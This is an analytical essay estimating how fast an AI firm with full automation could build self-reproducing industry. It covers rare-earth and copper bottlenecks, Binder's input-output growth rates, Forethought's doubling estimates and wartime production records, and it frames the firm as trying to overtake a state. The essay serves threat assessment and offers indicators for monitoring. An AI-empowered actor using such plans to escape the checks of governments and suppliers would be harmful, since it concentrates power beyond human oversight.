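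Machine tools and bearings come from more countries, but the best ones depend on a few specialists. Fanuc of Japan and Siemens of Germany make many of the electronic controllers. A firm with a large lead in AI could probably write better control software within weeks. Guide rails, spindles and bearings would be harder, because grinding them to within a thousandth of a millimetre takes very accurate machines and long practice. Cutting tools wear out and need replacing. Most are made of tungsten carbide, and the price of tungsten rose sixfold between early 2024 and spring 2026 as new export controls took effect.

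Copper is easier to buy than the others because traders sell it on open exchanges, so a rich firm could outbid other users for a long time. But a firm that doubled every year would eventually need new mines. In *From Discovery to Delay*, Manalo (2026) found that 203 operating mines of all kinds had taken an average of 14 years to go from discovery to production. Another 29 mines that have not opened will take nearly 30 years on average, mainly because of permits. S&P Global (2024) puts the average at almost 29 years in the United States and 20 in Australia.

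These averages overstate the wait for a firm in a hurry, because they include years when demand for the metal was too low to justify mining. The firm could buy a deposit that already has its permits and might then build the mine in three to five years, but few such deposits are available. The Resolution copper mine in Arizona was expected to open in 2030, 35 years after the deposit was discovered, but may now not open until the mid-2030s. The project gained control of the land and federal environmental approval in March 2026, but it still needs state permits, and the ore is a kilometre underground.

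### China's rare-earth controls since 2025

In April 2025 China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, and for magnets that contain them. By May its magnet exports had fallen to about a quarter of their level a year earlier, and Ford closed a Chicago car plant for a week because it could not get enough magnets. China then granted more licences, and exports had recovered by August, but magnets from outside China still cost much more.

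Some magnet makers adapted partly by replacing dysprosium and terbium with holmium, another rare earth, according to Kim, Dhir and colleagues' *With new export controls on critical minerals, supply concentration risks become reality*. In October 2025 China announced controls on holmium and four other rare earths. It also planned to require licences for foreign-made goods that contained Chinese rare earths or were made using Chinese technology. In November, after Presidents Xi and Trump met, China suspended these measures for a year. In November 2026 it extended the suspension only until 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The April 2025 licence requirements remain in force, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

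China has also targeted individual companies. On 22 June 2026 it banned exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to ten American organisations, including MP Materials, which runs the only working rare-earth mine in the United States. Companies in other countries are also barred from passing Chinese goods on to them, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *China Hits Back*. China was retaliating after the Pentagon added dozens of Chinese companies to a list of firms it links to China's military. An AI firm that was visibly trying to become an industrial power would be an obvious target for a similar ban.

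### Could better AI get around a shortage?

Past shortages show how long substitution takes.

| Shortage | What buyers did | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Natural rubber, United States, 1942 | Raised output of synthetic rubber from about 8,000 tonnes a year to over 700,000 | About 3 years |
| Ball bearings, Germany, 1943 | Used stocks, bought from Sweden and redesigned machines | Less than a year |
| Rare earths, Japan, 2010 | Honda and Daido Steel made a hybrid-car motor without heavy rare earths such as dysprosium | 6 years |
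| Western machine tools, Russia, 2022 | Switched largely to Chinese ones | 1 to 2 years |
| Dysprosium and terbium, 2025 | Switched to holmium | Within 6 months |

The fastest substitutions used something that already existed. After American bombers hit the German ball-bearing industry, manufacturers found that many machines could use simpler bearings, and the US Strategic Bombing Survey found that the attacks had no measurable effect on essential war production. Chemists already knew how to make synthetic rubber, but it took longer because the US government had to build dozens of plants. Honda's magnet needed a new manufacturing process and tests in a car.

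Better AI would save the most time in cases like Honda's, by finding a workable magnet recipe in weeks or months, but someone would still have to test the magnet in hot motors and build a plant. If design took half of the six years, instant design would still leave three years of work. The IEA reports that Japan cut its total use of rare earths by 30% from the 2010 level, so even a determined national effort only reduced the country's dependence.

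Redesigning the product may work better than looking for a new magnet. Tesla's first Model S, in 2012, had an induction motor, which contains no permanent magnets. Induction motors are heavier for the same power, which matters a great deal in a robot's wrist but little in a pump fixed to a factory floor. The head of MP Materials, cited by S&P Global, says a major magnet buyer has already removed heavy rare earths from its specification. Cable makers can replace copper with aluminium if they make the conductor's cross-section about 60% larger. A firm that designed all its own machines could use fewer materials throughout, as the NASA team did, but it would have to accept heavier or less efficient equipment.

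AI-guided exploration would do little to speed up copper supply, because miners already know of many deposits they have not developed. S&P Global's *Copper Discoveries Lag as Industry Focuses on Expansion Over Addition* (2026) counts 263 major discoveries since 1990, of which 165 are not yet producing. Only 17 of those 165 have reached construction or the stage just before production. AI could help more at existing mines. The world mines about 23 million tonnes of copper a year, so getting 10% more from the same operations would add 2.3 million tonnes, which is more than the largest mine produces. This often would not require a new permit.

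Recycling is a poor source of metal for a firm that grows very fast. The IEA thinks recycling could reduce the need for newly mined rare earths by up to 35% by 2050. But if the firm doubles its purchases every year and its machines last ten years, the machines it scraps in a given year contain about a thousandth as much metal as the ones it builds that year. It would have to buy scrap from others, and that supply is limited too.

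### A firm that trades freely and a firm that is cut off

Rare earth prices matter little to a firm that can buy from any supplier. The IEA calculates that tripling those prices would add 0.1% to the cost of a car. In spring 2026 European buyers were paying around five times the Chinese price for gallium, dysprosium and terbium, which an AI firm could easily afford. A firm that can buy from any supplier is limited mainly by its export earnings at first, and later by how fast its suppliers can expand.

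The size of the supply outside China matters much more to a firm that China has cut off. A humanoid robot contains perhaps 3 kilograms of strong magnets, so the 1.6 million robots in the slower case above would need 4,800 tonnes. China exported 58,000 tonnes of magnets in 2024, according to Kim and colleagues, so a firm that could buy there would need about 8% of a year's exports. Makers outside China probably produce about 15,000 tonnes a year. The cut-off firm would need about a third of that for its first robots and, if it doubled its purchases every year, more than all of it two years later. It would also need magnets for its other motors.

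A stockpile would help for a while. The IEA estimates that a reserve equal to a year of rare-earth and magnet imports for all countries outside China would have a net running cost of only about $200 million. But a stock that would last ten years at the firm's present rate of use would run out in about three if that rate doubled every year. Buying that much would also push up prices and alert China.

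The firm could finance its own magnet supply chain. The IEA estimates that meeting demand outside China would require about $60 billion of investment over the next decade, which the largest AI companies can afford. Builders would still have to wait for equipment and learn to run it. A well-funded firm might have a working mine-to-magnet chain in four to seven years if it started with an existing mine, and perhaps a year or two sooner with much better AI. If its own government or America's allies also cut it off, it would lose German and Japanese machine tools, which would probably take longer to replace than the magnets.

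### Signs of growing independence

An assessor should track the share of each new plant's cost that goes to outside suppliers, and list the suppliers that the firm could not replace within a year. Measuring the share by weight would be misleading, because the parts that are hardest to make are often light. A fall in the cost share from, say, 20% to 5% over several generations of plant would be real progress if the plants kept working as well as before. Machine tools are especially informative, because a firm that equips a new factory mostly with tools from its own factories, including the controllers, guide rails and bearings, has filled one of the hardest gaps in what it can make.

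To buy rare-earth magnets without depending on China, the firm would need a plant elsewhere that ships them every month and whose ore, refined metal and spare parts also come from outside China. China's share of rare-earth refining has fallen somewhat, from over 90% in 2023 to 85% in 2025, according to Enlit World. A new mine outside China does little for the firm if the ore still goes to China for refining.

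A firm no longer depends on a supplier if it can go six months without deliveries and keep building new plants at the same rate without running down its stocks. An actual interruption would be the best evidence of this. The firm is still dependent if its import bill doubles whenever its capital does, or if its production lines stop while it waits for an export licence.

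## How fast automated industry could reproduce itself

A country that builds more factories today soon runs short of people to work in them. That limit would disappear if robots could do every job in mines, plants and building sites, and factories could make the robots. Each year's output could go into more factories and machines, which would raise the next year's output. Industry's doubling time would then depend on how long its existing equipment took to produce an equal amount of new equipment. Davidson guessed about a year, which can be checked against official industrial statistics.

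### An economy with one product

Suppose an economy makes a single product, which people can either consume or install as capital. Then

growth rate = share of output reinvested / capital-output ratio − depreciation rate

The capital-output ratio is the value of capital divided by annual output, and depreciation is the share of capital that wears out each year. The Federal Reserve's *Financial Accounts of the United States* (2022) put US fixed assets at $87 trillion in the third quarter of 2022, a little over three times annual output. If the ratio is 3, depreciation is 5% and all output is reinvested, the economy grows by 1/3 − 0.05, or about 28% a year, and doubles in roughly two and a half years.

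Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce. If they reinvest the other fifth, the same formula gives 0.2/3 − 0.05, or 1.7% a year, which is close to actual growth. People could save more, but as Binder points out, extra factories would be of little use without workers.

The 28% is low for an economy devoted only to growth, because much of the $87 trillion is houses, roads and public buildings. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Current-Cost Net Stock of Fixed Assets* (2025) puts private capital other than housing at $35.9 trillion in 2024, or about 1.2 years of output. Even that includes a lot of capital that isn't used to make machines. According to CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*, American hotels and restaurants had $1 trillion of capital in 2023, four times as much as the plants that make metal. If growth were the only goal, the economy would stop adding hotels and use the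 steel and concrete to build steelworks, cement plants and machine factories.

A made-up example with two industries shows how much this helps. Making $1 of machines uses 40 cents of steel. To produce $1 of output a year, a machine factory needs 50 cents of machines and a steelworks needs $1.50. Making $1 of machines a year therefore takes 50 cents of machines in the factory and 60 cents in the steelworks (0.4 × $1.50), or $1.10 in total. If a tenth of all machines wear out each year, the growth rate is 1/1.10 − 0.10, or 0.81 a year, and output doubles every ten months.

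### Binder's calculation with 398 industries

Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) does the same sum for the whole US economy. It uses input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed them in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used them to predict American steel needs in 1950 to within a couple of percentage points, according to Binder. The main equation divides each industry's output among its uses:

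x = Ax + Bx′ + Dx + c + e

- x is the yearly output of each industry, and x′ is how fast that output is growing.
- A is the goods an industry uses up for each dollar of its output, such as the steel in a car.
- B is the equipment and buildings it needs for each dollar of yearly output.
- D is what it needs each year to replace worn-out capital.
- c is what households consume, and e is exports.

If households consume nothing, there is no foreign trade, and every industry grows at the same rate g, the equation becomes

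(I − A − D)x = gBx

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves x unchanged. Only one value of g gives every industry a positive output. This is the Von Neumann growth rate, named after the mathematician John von Neumann, and it is the fastest rate that the economy can keep up with its present production methods. The solution also gives the mix of industries that achieves it.

The data on purchases come from the 2017 tables, the latest detailed set. Other government figures give the value of each industry's equipment and buildings, broken down into about 60 types. Private plant and buildings are worth about $27 trillion, and Binder adds $7 trillion for the public roads, water systems and power companies that industry relies on. The calculation also includes two new industries, one making robots and the other running data centres for the AI that replaces workers.

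The fastest-growing economy looks very different from today's.

| Industry | Share of output now | Share at maximum growth |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |
| Robots | – | 1.4% |
| Data centres | – | 0.5% |

### From 0.85 to 0.32

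Binder starts with free labour and adds one cost at a time. The growth rates in the table are continuous, so the doubling time is 0.693 divided by the rate. Round-the-clock staffing means plants run day and night, as in wartime, with normal stops for maintenance.

| Assumption added | Rate with round-the-clock staffing | Doubling time | Rate at present hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 0.85 | 10 months | 0.61 |
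| Robots and computing cost money | 0.79 | 11 months | 0.56 |
| Ores and fuels cost more | 0.70 | 12 months | 0.51 |
| Construction takes time | 0.59 | 14 months | 0.45 |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 26 months | 0.23 |

**Robots and computing.** Replacing workers costs little in the main case because Binder assumes that a $30,000 robot does the work of about four full-time employees. An AI server costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre, and replaces 130 workers. The number of workers each server replaces depends on an estimate of how much computation matches a human brain, which could be a hundred times too high or too low.

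If these costs were ten times as high, the growth rate in the series would fall from 0.79 to 0.46, and the doubling time would rise from 11 months to 18. That is a bigger slowdown than Binder suggests in the August essay, which says that even a tenfold increase would not slow growth significantly. A tenfold cost is quite possible for early robots. For the same work, a $100,000 robot that works at a third of a person's speed costs ten times as much as a $30,000 robot that works as fast as a person.

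**Ores and fuels.** Miners dig the richest deposits first, so each tonne of metal takes more rock and more equipment as an economy grows. Copper is the most serious case among the common metals, with its average grade falling from about 2% in 1900 to 0.5% today. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's capital would mean mining about as much as has ever been mined. Binder estimates that this would raise the capital needed for each tonne by 40%, and that a tenfold expansion would more than triple it. Below about 0.1% copper, the atoms are locked inside ordinary rock and extraction costs jump. Aluminium could replace copper in most wiring before grades fall that far, and iron, which matters most for machinery, gets only slightly harder to mine.

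Counting metals alone, Binder finds that the growth rate falls by only about 0.02. Oil is a bigger problem. About half of the recoverable oil is gone, and the rest could support roughly one doubling of the world's capital but not a fivefold increase. By CEIC's figures, oil and gas extraction also uses five times as much capital as the rest of American mining, excluding support services, so rising costs there slow the whole economy. These estimates are for growth on a world scale, however. A firm's first few doublings would use a small part of the world's ore and oil, and the firm would have trouble getting permits and equipment long before the deposits ran low.

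**Clean power.** If an economy ran on electricity and burned no fossil fuels, Binder's growth rate at the costs expected for 2030 would be 0.45 with solar power and four-hour batteries, or 0.50 with nuclear power, compared with 0.79 for today's fuels. Growth is slower because solar plants and reactors need more capital for the same energy, and the economy has to build that capital first. These rates don't include construction time. Adding the delays from the main calculation would reduce the solar rate to about 0.40, a doubling time of 21 months. The 0.59 in the table therefore doesn't apply to an economy that has given up fossil fuels.

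While a factory is being built, the steel in it produces nothing. If the economy grows at rate g and capital waits t years before entering service, the economy must set aside e^(g × t) times as much capital as it would without the wait. At a growth rate of 0.6 per year, a one-year wait raises the amount by 82%. The main case assumes an average wait of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. Because builders add materials gradually, a six-month average wait corresponds to about a year of construction.

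Slower construction reduces the growth rate less than one might expect. If every building took as long as TSMC's first Arizona fab, about three and a half years, the rate would still be roughly 0.5 before ore costs, because half of the new capital is equipment and a slower-growing economy loses less by waiting. The calculation does not include time spent in a queue, such as a five-year wait for a gas turbine, which ties up no materials but still leaves the buyer without a turbine.

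**Consumption.** The last step uses economists' standard model of saving, in which

growth rate = (maximum growth rate − ρ) / θ

Here ρ is the rate at which people discount the future per year, and θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal. Most estimates of θ are between 1 and 2. Binder's example gives 0.32, so a little over half of the potential growth occurs.

For a firm trying to overtake a state, 0.59 is the better guide, because a firm has no population to feed and can reinvest everything left after it pays its owners, lenders and taxes. If those payments took a fifth of what would otherwise go into growth, the figure would fall to 0.47.

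Binder also repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 rich countries, using less detailed data. Excluding Britain and Ireland, whose figures are unreliable, the rates range from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France. The United States' rate is 0.54, equal to the average, so the fast growth does not seem to depend on anything specific to American industry.

### Getting there from today's economy

The Von Neumann rate applies only once the economy has the right mix of industries, and today's economy has too many shops and too few machine-tool plants. Binder models the shift to that mix with 71 industries and an imaginary planner who divides each industry's output between consumption and investment without letting anyone's living standards fall. According to the turnpike theorem, the best plan over a long enough period is nearly always to move quickly to the fastest-growing mix, stay there, and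 switch to the goods people ultimately want only near the end.

Machinery and metals output can double within months because these industries start small. Electricity is the slowest of the essential industries to double because it is already large and needs a lot of capital. The table shows how long the first and second doublings of electricity output take if plants run round the clock.

| Share of output saved | No construction lag | Half-year lag | One-year lag |
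|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.6 years, then 1.9 | 4.3 years, then 2.3 | 5.8 years, then 2.6 |
| 30% | 3.8 years, then 2.8 | 5.3 years, then 3.2 | 6.7 years, then over 3 |

Binder's summary that electricity would take about four years to double and about two more to double again comes from the middle case, which assumes that half of output is saved and the lag is half a year. Saving more than about 70% of output hardly helps, because the machinery makers cannot expand any faster. Tearing down unneeded buildings for their materials speeds growth up by a few months at most.

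Even four years looks optimistic for the United States. Doubling the country's average electricity use in that time means adding about 125 GW a year, roughly six times what the new plants planned for 2026 would supply. Even if existing power stations met half of the increase by generating more, developers would still have to build three times as fast as they do now, starting immediately. The model also leaves out delays for permits and grid connections.

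### A formula for one firm

The series also has a much simpler model, which suits a firm better. Imagine an automated sector that starts with nothing. It reinvests all its output, so its capital K grows at rate g. The rest of the economy, with yearly output Y, also puts a share s of that output into it. Then

K′ = gK + sY

where K′ is the growth in capital per year. If Y stays constant, the solution after t years is

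K = (sY/g) × (e^(gt) − 1)

The new sector matches the old economy when it has as much capital, which is kY if k is the capital-output ratio. Setting K equal to kY and solving for the time gives

T = (1/g) × ln(1 + gk/s)

Suppose a firm invests $500 billion a year, nearly two and a half times what Alphabet spends now. US output is about $31 trillion, based on the manufacturing share in the National Association of Manufacturers' *Manufacturing in the United States*. Rounding that to $30 trillion makes s 1/60. With g at 0.6 and k at 3, gk/s is 108, the logarithm of 109 is 4.69, and T is 7.8 years.

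The table gives the time for other growth rates and budgets, again with a $30 trillion economy and a ratio of 3.

| Growth rate g | $100 billion a year | $500 billion a year | $2 trillion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 18.7 years | 13.4 years | 8.9 years |
| 0.45 | 13.3 years | 9.8 years | 6.8 years |
| 0.6 | 10.5 years | 7.8 years | 5.6 years |
| 0.9 | 7.4 years | 5.7 years | 4.1 years |

The growth rate affects the timeline more than spending does. At a rate of 0.6, spending five times as much saves a firm 2.7 years, while halving the rate to 0.3 delays a firm that spends $500 billion a year by more than five years. At the 0.6 rate, that firm takes 7.8 years. It puts in about $3.9 trillion from outside over that time, and the plants produce the other $86 trillion.

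Most of the capital arrives late. The firm has about $2 trillion after two years and $8 trillion after four, which is less than a tenth of its target. It passes $30 trillion only in the seventh year.

A ratio of 3 includes houses and roads in the capital the firm has to match. If the firm only had to match private business capital, the ratio would be about 1.2 and the time would be 6.3 years. If the rest of the economy grows at 3% a year, that adds about five months to the 7.8 years. A late start matters more. Every figure in the table is counted from the point when machines can do all the work, so any delay in reaching that point adds its full length to the total.

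### Forethought's two estimates

Forethought's research note on the industrial explosion gives two estimates of how long it could take the number of robots to double. Both are about a year.

The first compares the $2.6 trillion of value that US manufacturing added in 2022 with its $5.4 trillion of capital. At that rate, manufacturers need about two years to produce value equal to their capital. Official figures fit those amounts. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Domestic Product* (2024) puts the value added at $2.68 trillion, and CEIC shows $2.8 trillion of capital in the half of manufacturing that makes non-durable goods such as food and chemicals. The note's printed formula for the doubling time mistakenly divides value added by capital, but its calculation correctly divides capital by value added.

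Forethought reduces this to a year or less, mainly by assuming that having AI direct the work would make the same plant two to four times as productive. It offsets the cost of labour, about half of value added, against the gain from running day and night. It leaves out wear and the compounding that occurs because each new machine can start producing before the full set is complete. If 7% of the capital wears out each year, correcting for both gives a doubling time of about 1.7 years before any gain from AI.

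Two other problems with the data bias the estimate in opposite directions. Manufacturers also rely on mines, railways and power stations, which use more capital per dollar of output, so reproduction should take longer than estimated. But the $5.4 trillion probably includes intellectual property. Chemical companies, including drug makers, account for $1.5 trillion of the total, and much of that is past research that new factories would not have to repeat. Binder's tables avoid both problems because they cover the whole supply chain and count only equipment and buildings.

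The second estimate starts from how soon a robot earns back its price, which is about five months on Forethought's assumptions. Forethought lengthens this to one or two years to account for building the robot factories and the extra cost of building them quickly. It then shortens the estimate because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of a robot's price. Forethought rightly gives this method less weight, since the adjustments are larger than the number they adjust.

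The agreement between Forethought and Binder is weaker evidence than it looks because the two are not independent. Forethought thanks Binder and Binder's collaborator Constantin Arnscheidt for suggesting the first method. After allowing for practical delays, the note concludes that the first doublings would take "on the order of a few years". The number of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars in use has doubled about every two years when demand was strong. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

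### Could better technology speed this up?

Binder's calculation assumes that technology stays at 2017 methods, which suited human workers. Much would change in a plant without people, even without new science. It would need no car park, and its machines could stand closer together. The third part of the series, *Going faster*, covers improvements of this kind, which should make growth considerably faster, according to the August essay.

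A fast-growing economy would also build more cheaply, a point raised in Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a July 2026 interview with Binder. Building a factory to last 50 years makes little sense if better ones will surround it in five. An economy with a capital-output ratio of 1.5 and 5% annual depreciation would grow 62% a year. If cheaper, less durable buildings cut the ratio to 1.2 but doubled depreciation to 10%, it would grow 73% a year.

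Learning from experience could speed this up further. In many industries, costs fall by a steady percentage each time production doubles. If robots and factories take half as much work to make, they can copy themselves twice as fast. Forethought collects estimates of how many doublings halve the cost. The figure is about three for the economy as a whole, between one and ten for chemicals, and one for robots, though the robot estimate comes from an investment firm that does not publish its data. The note's own estimate is between one and five.

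Suppose the first doubling takes a year. Davidson's calculation for outgrowing the world uses nine doublings, which would take nine years without learning. If learning halves costs every five doublings, all nine would take 5.5 years. They would take 4.2 years if costs halve every three doublings, and two years if costs halve with every doubling.

A firm could not count on this from the start. Learning curves usually depend on an industry's total past output. Humanoid robots are so new that a single large order can double that total, but people have been making steel for centuries. The world's experience with steel or concrete would barely change as the firm's capital grew from $1 trillion to $2 trillion. Construction would be the largest industry in Binder's fast-growing economy, and American builders produce less per worker than they did in 1970, despite decades more practice.

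Nanotechnology is even more speculative. Small things can copy themselves faster than large ones. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so Forethought suggests that very small machines might eventually double in days or weeks. Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doublings and for factories that place individual atoms in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* One reader of the original note proposed growing masses of tiny organisms and merging them into large "biorobots" that would build ordinary factories.

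Flies and rats show that fast self-copying is physically possible, but they build their copies from food and cannot make machine tools. Forethought also extends the learning curves until there are about 100 trillion robots, using 5% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. At that point, the doubling time is a few days with slow learning, a few hours with medium learning, and about 0.03 seconds with fast learning. The last figure shows how little such a long extrapolation can be trusted. Nobody has built a machine of any size that copies itself from raw materials, so planners should watch for the possibility of doubling times of weeks but not include it in a forecast.

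### How far to trust the method

When Vasco Grilo reposted the July interview in September 2026, he commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little evidence about how likely it is. That is a fair criticism, because the Von Neumann rate is the maximum growth rate for given production methods. It can be used to rebut economists who think physical production could never grow by more than a few percent a year, but whether a particular firm could get near that maximum depends on several things that the tables leave out.

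**Single suppliers.** Dividing the economy into 398 industries is still too coarse to show where one company controls an essential part. The capital figures cover only about 70 groups, so chip factories get the same capital per dollar of output as the rest of the electronics industry. When a reader raised the problem of chips, Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an economy needs, and that making more can offset longer waits. Binder added that a larger sector could hide a bottleneck and promised to look into it.

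An input that makes up a tiny share of costs can still limit how fast an economy grows. ASML plans to increase its output of EUV machines by about 30% a year, which would double it every 2.6 years. An economy that doubled every 14 months and needed those machines in fixed proportion would soon have to slow to ASML's growth rate, unless it learned to use fewer of them. The model also has no foreign trade. It treats imported magnets and bearings as if American plants could make them with ordinary American equipment, so it assumes complete closure from the first day.

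**Full automation.** The calculation starts once machines can do every job in production, including repairing one another, and the research behind them is finished. If a few tasks still needed people, a national economy could move workers whose jobs had been automated into them, but a single firm would have to hire people away from other employers. Until the robots are good enough, the firm grows more like an ordinary manufacturer with very good software.

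The 0.59 figure describes an entire supply chain, from the mine to the finished robot, growing together. A firm that owned only the robot factories would have to buy its steel and electricity, and its suppliers might choose to raise prices rather than expand faster. While the firm is small, it can buy what it needs from existing suppliers and might grow faster than 0.59 for a time. Once it uses a large part of the country's machine tools or power, it can grow only as fast as those industries do, unless it builds its own. The tables also measure everything in dollars at 2017 prices, and those prices would change a great deal if machinery output rose 16-fold.

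A growth rate of 0.3 to 0.6 per year, or a doubling time of about 14 to 28 months, is therefore a reasonable range for a firm that has full automation and can still trade freely. Much faster growth would need production methods that do not exist yet. A firm that lacks full automation, or that has lost a supplier it cannot replace, could grow much more slowly.

### Measuring a firm's own growth rate

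A firm's plant can grow quickly just because investors keep paying for it, so an assessor needs to separate purchases from self-reproduction. Suppose a firm's plant grows from $2 trillion to $3.2 trillion in a year, and the firm bought $500 billion of the increase with outside money. Its own plants contributed the other $700 billion, so it is reproducing itself at about 35% a year, although its total grew by 60%. Existing factories acquired through takeovers count as purchases.

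The firm has achieved self-reproduction if this rate stays above about 30% for two or three years while outside money becomes a smaller share of the total, and if tonnes of steel and numbers of machines rise along with the dollar figures. The growth would also have to include the things that are slow to build, above all power stations. If the stock of plant grows by about the same amount every year, in line with the firm's budget, the factories are not yet reproducing themselves.

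## Putting the steps on a timetable

A firm could work on all these inputs at once. It could order turbines, break ground on a chip factory, buy a mine and start durability tests on robots in the same month. But some steps have to wait for others, so the finishing date depends on which sequence of dependent steps takes longest.

### The critical path

Engineers at the chemical company DuPont and the computer maker Remington Rand worked out how to find that chain in the late 1950s. In their critical-path method, a planner lists every step, how long it takes and which steps have to come first. For each step,

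earliest finish = its own duration + the latest finish among the steps it waits for

The critical path is the chain of steps that ends last. Every other step has slack, the amount of time it can slip without delaying the project.

Suppose a factory needs a building (12 months), machines (18 months) and a power connection (36 months). Work on all three can start on the same day, and six months of trial running follow once all three are finished, so the factory opens after 42 months. If AI halves the construction time, the factory still opens after 42 months, because the power connection still takes 36. Cutting the power connection to 15 months saves 18 months rather than 21, because the machines still take 18.

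### American industry in the Second World War

Before World War II, workers built American aircraft largely by hand, according to Brian Potter's history, quoted in New Savanna's *How the US manufactured 300K airplanes for WWII in five years* (2024). The value of yearly output rose 70-fold between 1939 and 1944, and the airframe workforce grew from 59,000 in 1940 to 939,000 in 1943, according to the excerpt in Slackfeed's *How to Build 300,000 Airplanes in Five Years* (2024). On average, the value of output grew 2.3-fold a year.

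In 1940 car executives compared the parts they already made with the parts of a bomber and concluded that they could make all of them, Quigley writes. But they kept making civilian cars until February 1942, when the War Production Board, a federal agency founded the month before, stopped production. The industry went on to supply about a fifth of the country's war output.

Ford's bomber plant at Willow Run, Michigan, reached its target of one bomber an hour in 1944, about three years after construction began. Charles Sorensen, Ford's head of production, sketched the layout on hotel notepaper in January 1941, and construction started that April. The plant completed its first bomber in September 1942 and had made only 56 by the end of the year. Ford's staff were used to steel car parts, which could have oversized holes so that workers could adjust the fit by hand. Aluminium aircraft parts could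 not be made that way, and engineers from the bomber's designer had to help, according to General Aviation News' *Production miracles built the American air armada in World War II* (2020). In Sorensen's account, reproduced in Strategos' *Willow Run*, the plant took two years to build and met its schedule. It made 8,645 bombers in all, with engines from Buick, according to Assembly Magazine.

The Liberty ship was a plain cargo vessel that American builders adapted from a British design. They launched the first in September 1941 and built more than 2,710 by 1945, according to the National Park Service's *Ships from the Home Front*. Ships in the first batch took about 250 days each. By late 1943 a ship took about 30 days, but the first ship in each yard had taken more than six months, according to course notes from the University of Houston. Each new yard evidently had to learn for itself, even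 with a proven design.

Shipbuilders were shortening the critical path before the term existed. A hull usually spent the most time on the slipway, the ramp where workers assembled it, so yards built large sections elsewhere and joined them on the slipway. Average time on the slipway fell by 80% between a yard's first round of ships and its tenth, according to the naval-history blog Naval Gazing (2021). The *Robert E. Peary* spent less than five days there, but as a publicity exercise.

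The government had powers in these years that no firm has. It stopped car production, which freed plants, workers and steel all at once. It decided who got steel, copper and aluminium. It paid for many of the new factories, promised to buy what they made, and could seize a company that refused its orders. An AI firm can outbid other customers but cannot forbid them to buy. The Defense Production Act still gives the US government some of these powers, which the government could use on a firm's behalf, but the firm would then depend on the state it was trying to outweigh.

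### Two recent records

In 2019, Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, apparently working days only. Denain and Rivière say it took eight months to go from breaking ground to trial production. In 2024, Elon Musk's xAI set up its first Memphis data centre, with 100,000 Nvidia processors, in about 122 days.

| Project | Time to first output | What already existed |
|---|---|---|
| Willow Run | 17 months | A bomber design, Ford's engineers, engine factories |
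| First Liberty ship | 8 months | A British design, experienced shipbuilders |
| Tesla Shanghai | 8 months | A car already in production in California, imported parts, a supportive local government |
| xAI Memphis | 4 months | An empty appliance factory, finished chips, mobile generators |

The two modern projects were quick mainly because other companies had already done the slow work. xAI's 122 days did not include the time it took to make the chips or turbines. A firm that had used up the available empty buildings and spare generators could not build as quickly.

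Converting a factory can also save time. Denain and Rivière report that Ford took eight to ten months to switch its plant in Louisville, Kentucky, from petrol to electric vehicles, far less than a new Western factory would take, so an AI firm would probably start with conversions.

### What causes each delay

*Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024) lists five things that would limit even an AI smarter than a Nobel laureate: the speed of the outside world, a lack of data, problems too chaotic to predict, human constraints such as laws and habits, and the laws of physics. Amodei expected AI to find ways around many of them in time, for instance by inventing a faster kind of experiment. A commenter in the forum thread *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* doubts that anyone can be sure a given bottleneck has no workaround.

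A timetable needs a slightly different list, sorted by what would shorten each wait.

| Cause of delay | Example | What far better AI could do |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Plant layouts, permit applications | Cut months to days |
| Permission | Public comment periods, grid studies | Little, unless officials change the rules |
| Physical process | Three months for a wafer to pass through a fab | Nothing for a given process, but it might find a quicker one |
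| Trial and error | Chip yields, robot hands | Reduce the number of rounds |
| Suppliers' capacity | Gas turbines, EUV machines, precision gears | Raise output, if the suppliers cooperate |

Amodei's list covers most of this but leaves out suppliers whose output is already sold. If another customer has bought the next five years of turbines, the firm is held up by the supplier's full order book rather than by physics or a lack of data.

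That omission looks more important now than it did in 2024. The wait for a large gas turbine grew by years while AI was improving enormously, largely because AI companies' growth increased demand. Permission has turned out to be more flexible than the list suggests, at least for a firm willing to run turbines before it has permission and defend doing so in court. AI has advanced very quickly in fields that need no experiments or equipment beyond computers, such as mathematics and programming, as Amodei's reasoning would predict.

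### The robot build-up in AI 2027

The best-known timetable for an automated economy is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, and colleagues published in April 2025. In it, AI surpasses the best people at every mental task by December 2027. In 2028 the United States and China set up special economic zones, where governments waive most regulations and AI plans production. Investors put in trillions of dollars. Displaced office workers build the factories, following instructions that AI sends to their phones and smart glasses. By the end of that year the zones are producing a million robots a month.

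In the scenario, manufacturers convert existing factories, as they did in the Second World War, to make robots that then help build better factories. Superintelligent management speeds up the whole process. The scenario notes that a car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year, and it estimates that the zones' economy would double in about a year if cut off from the human economy, and faster with trade. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez in September 2025 that a rich company with superintelligence would probably buy car factories or partner with their owners. He expected making enough robots to be harder than teaching AI to control them.

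The wartime record fits a build-up of several years better than a build-up of one. Denain and Rivière expect production of about 200,000 humanoids a year at the end of 2027, so reaching a million a month twelve months later would require a 60-fold increase. The fastest growth in their list of past emergencies was in American synthetic rubber, at 4.65-fold a year. At that pace, a 60-fold increase takes two years and eight months. The increase is smaller if the million includes simpler machines, because factories already install 600,000 industrial robots a year, and a million a month is 20 times that.

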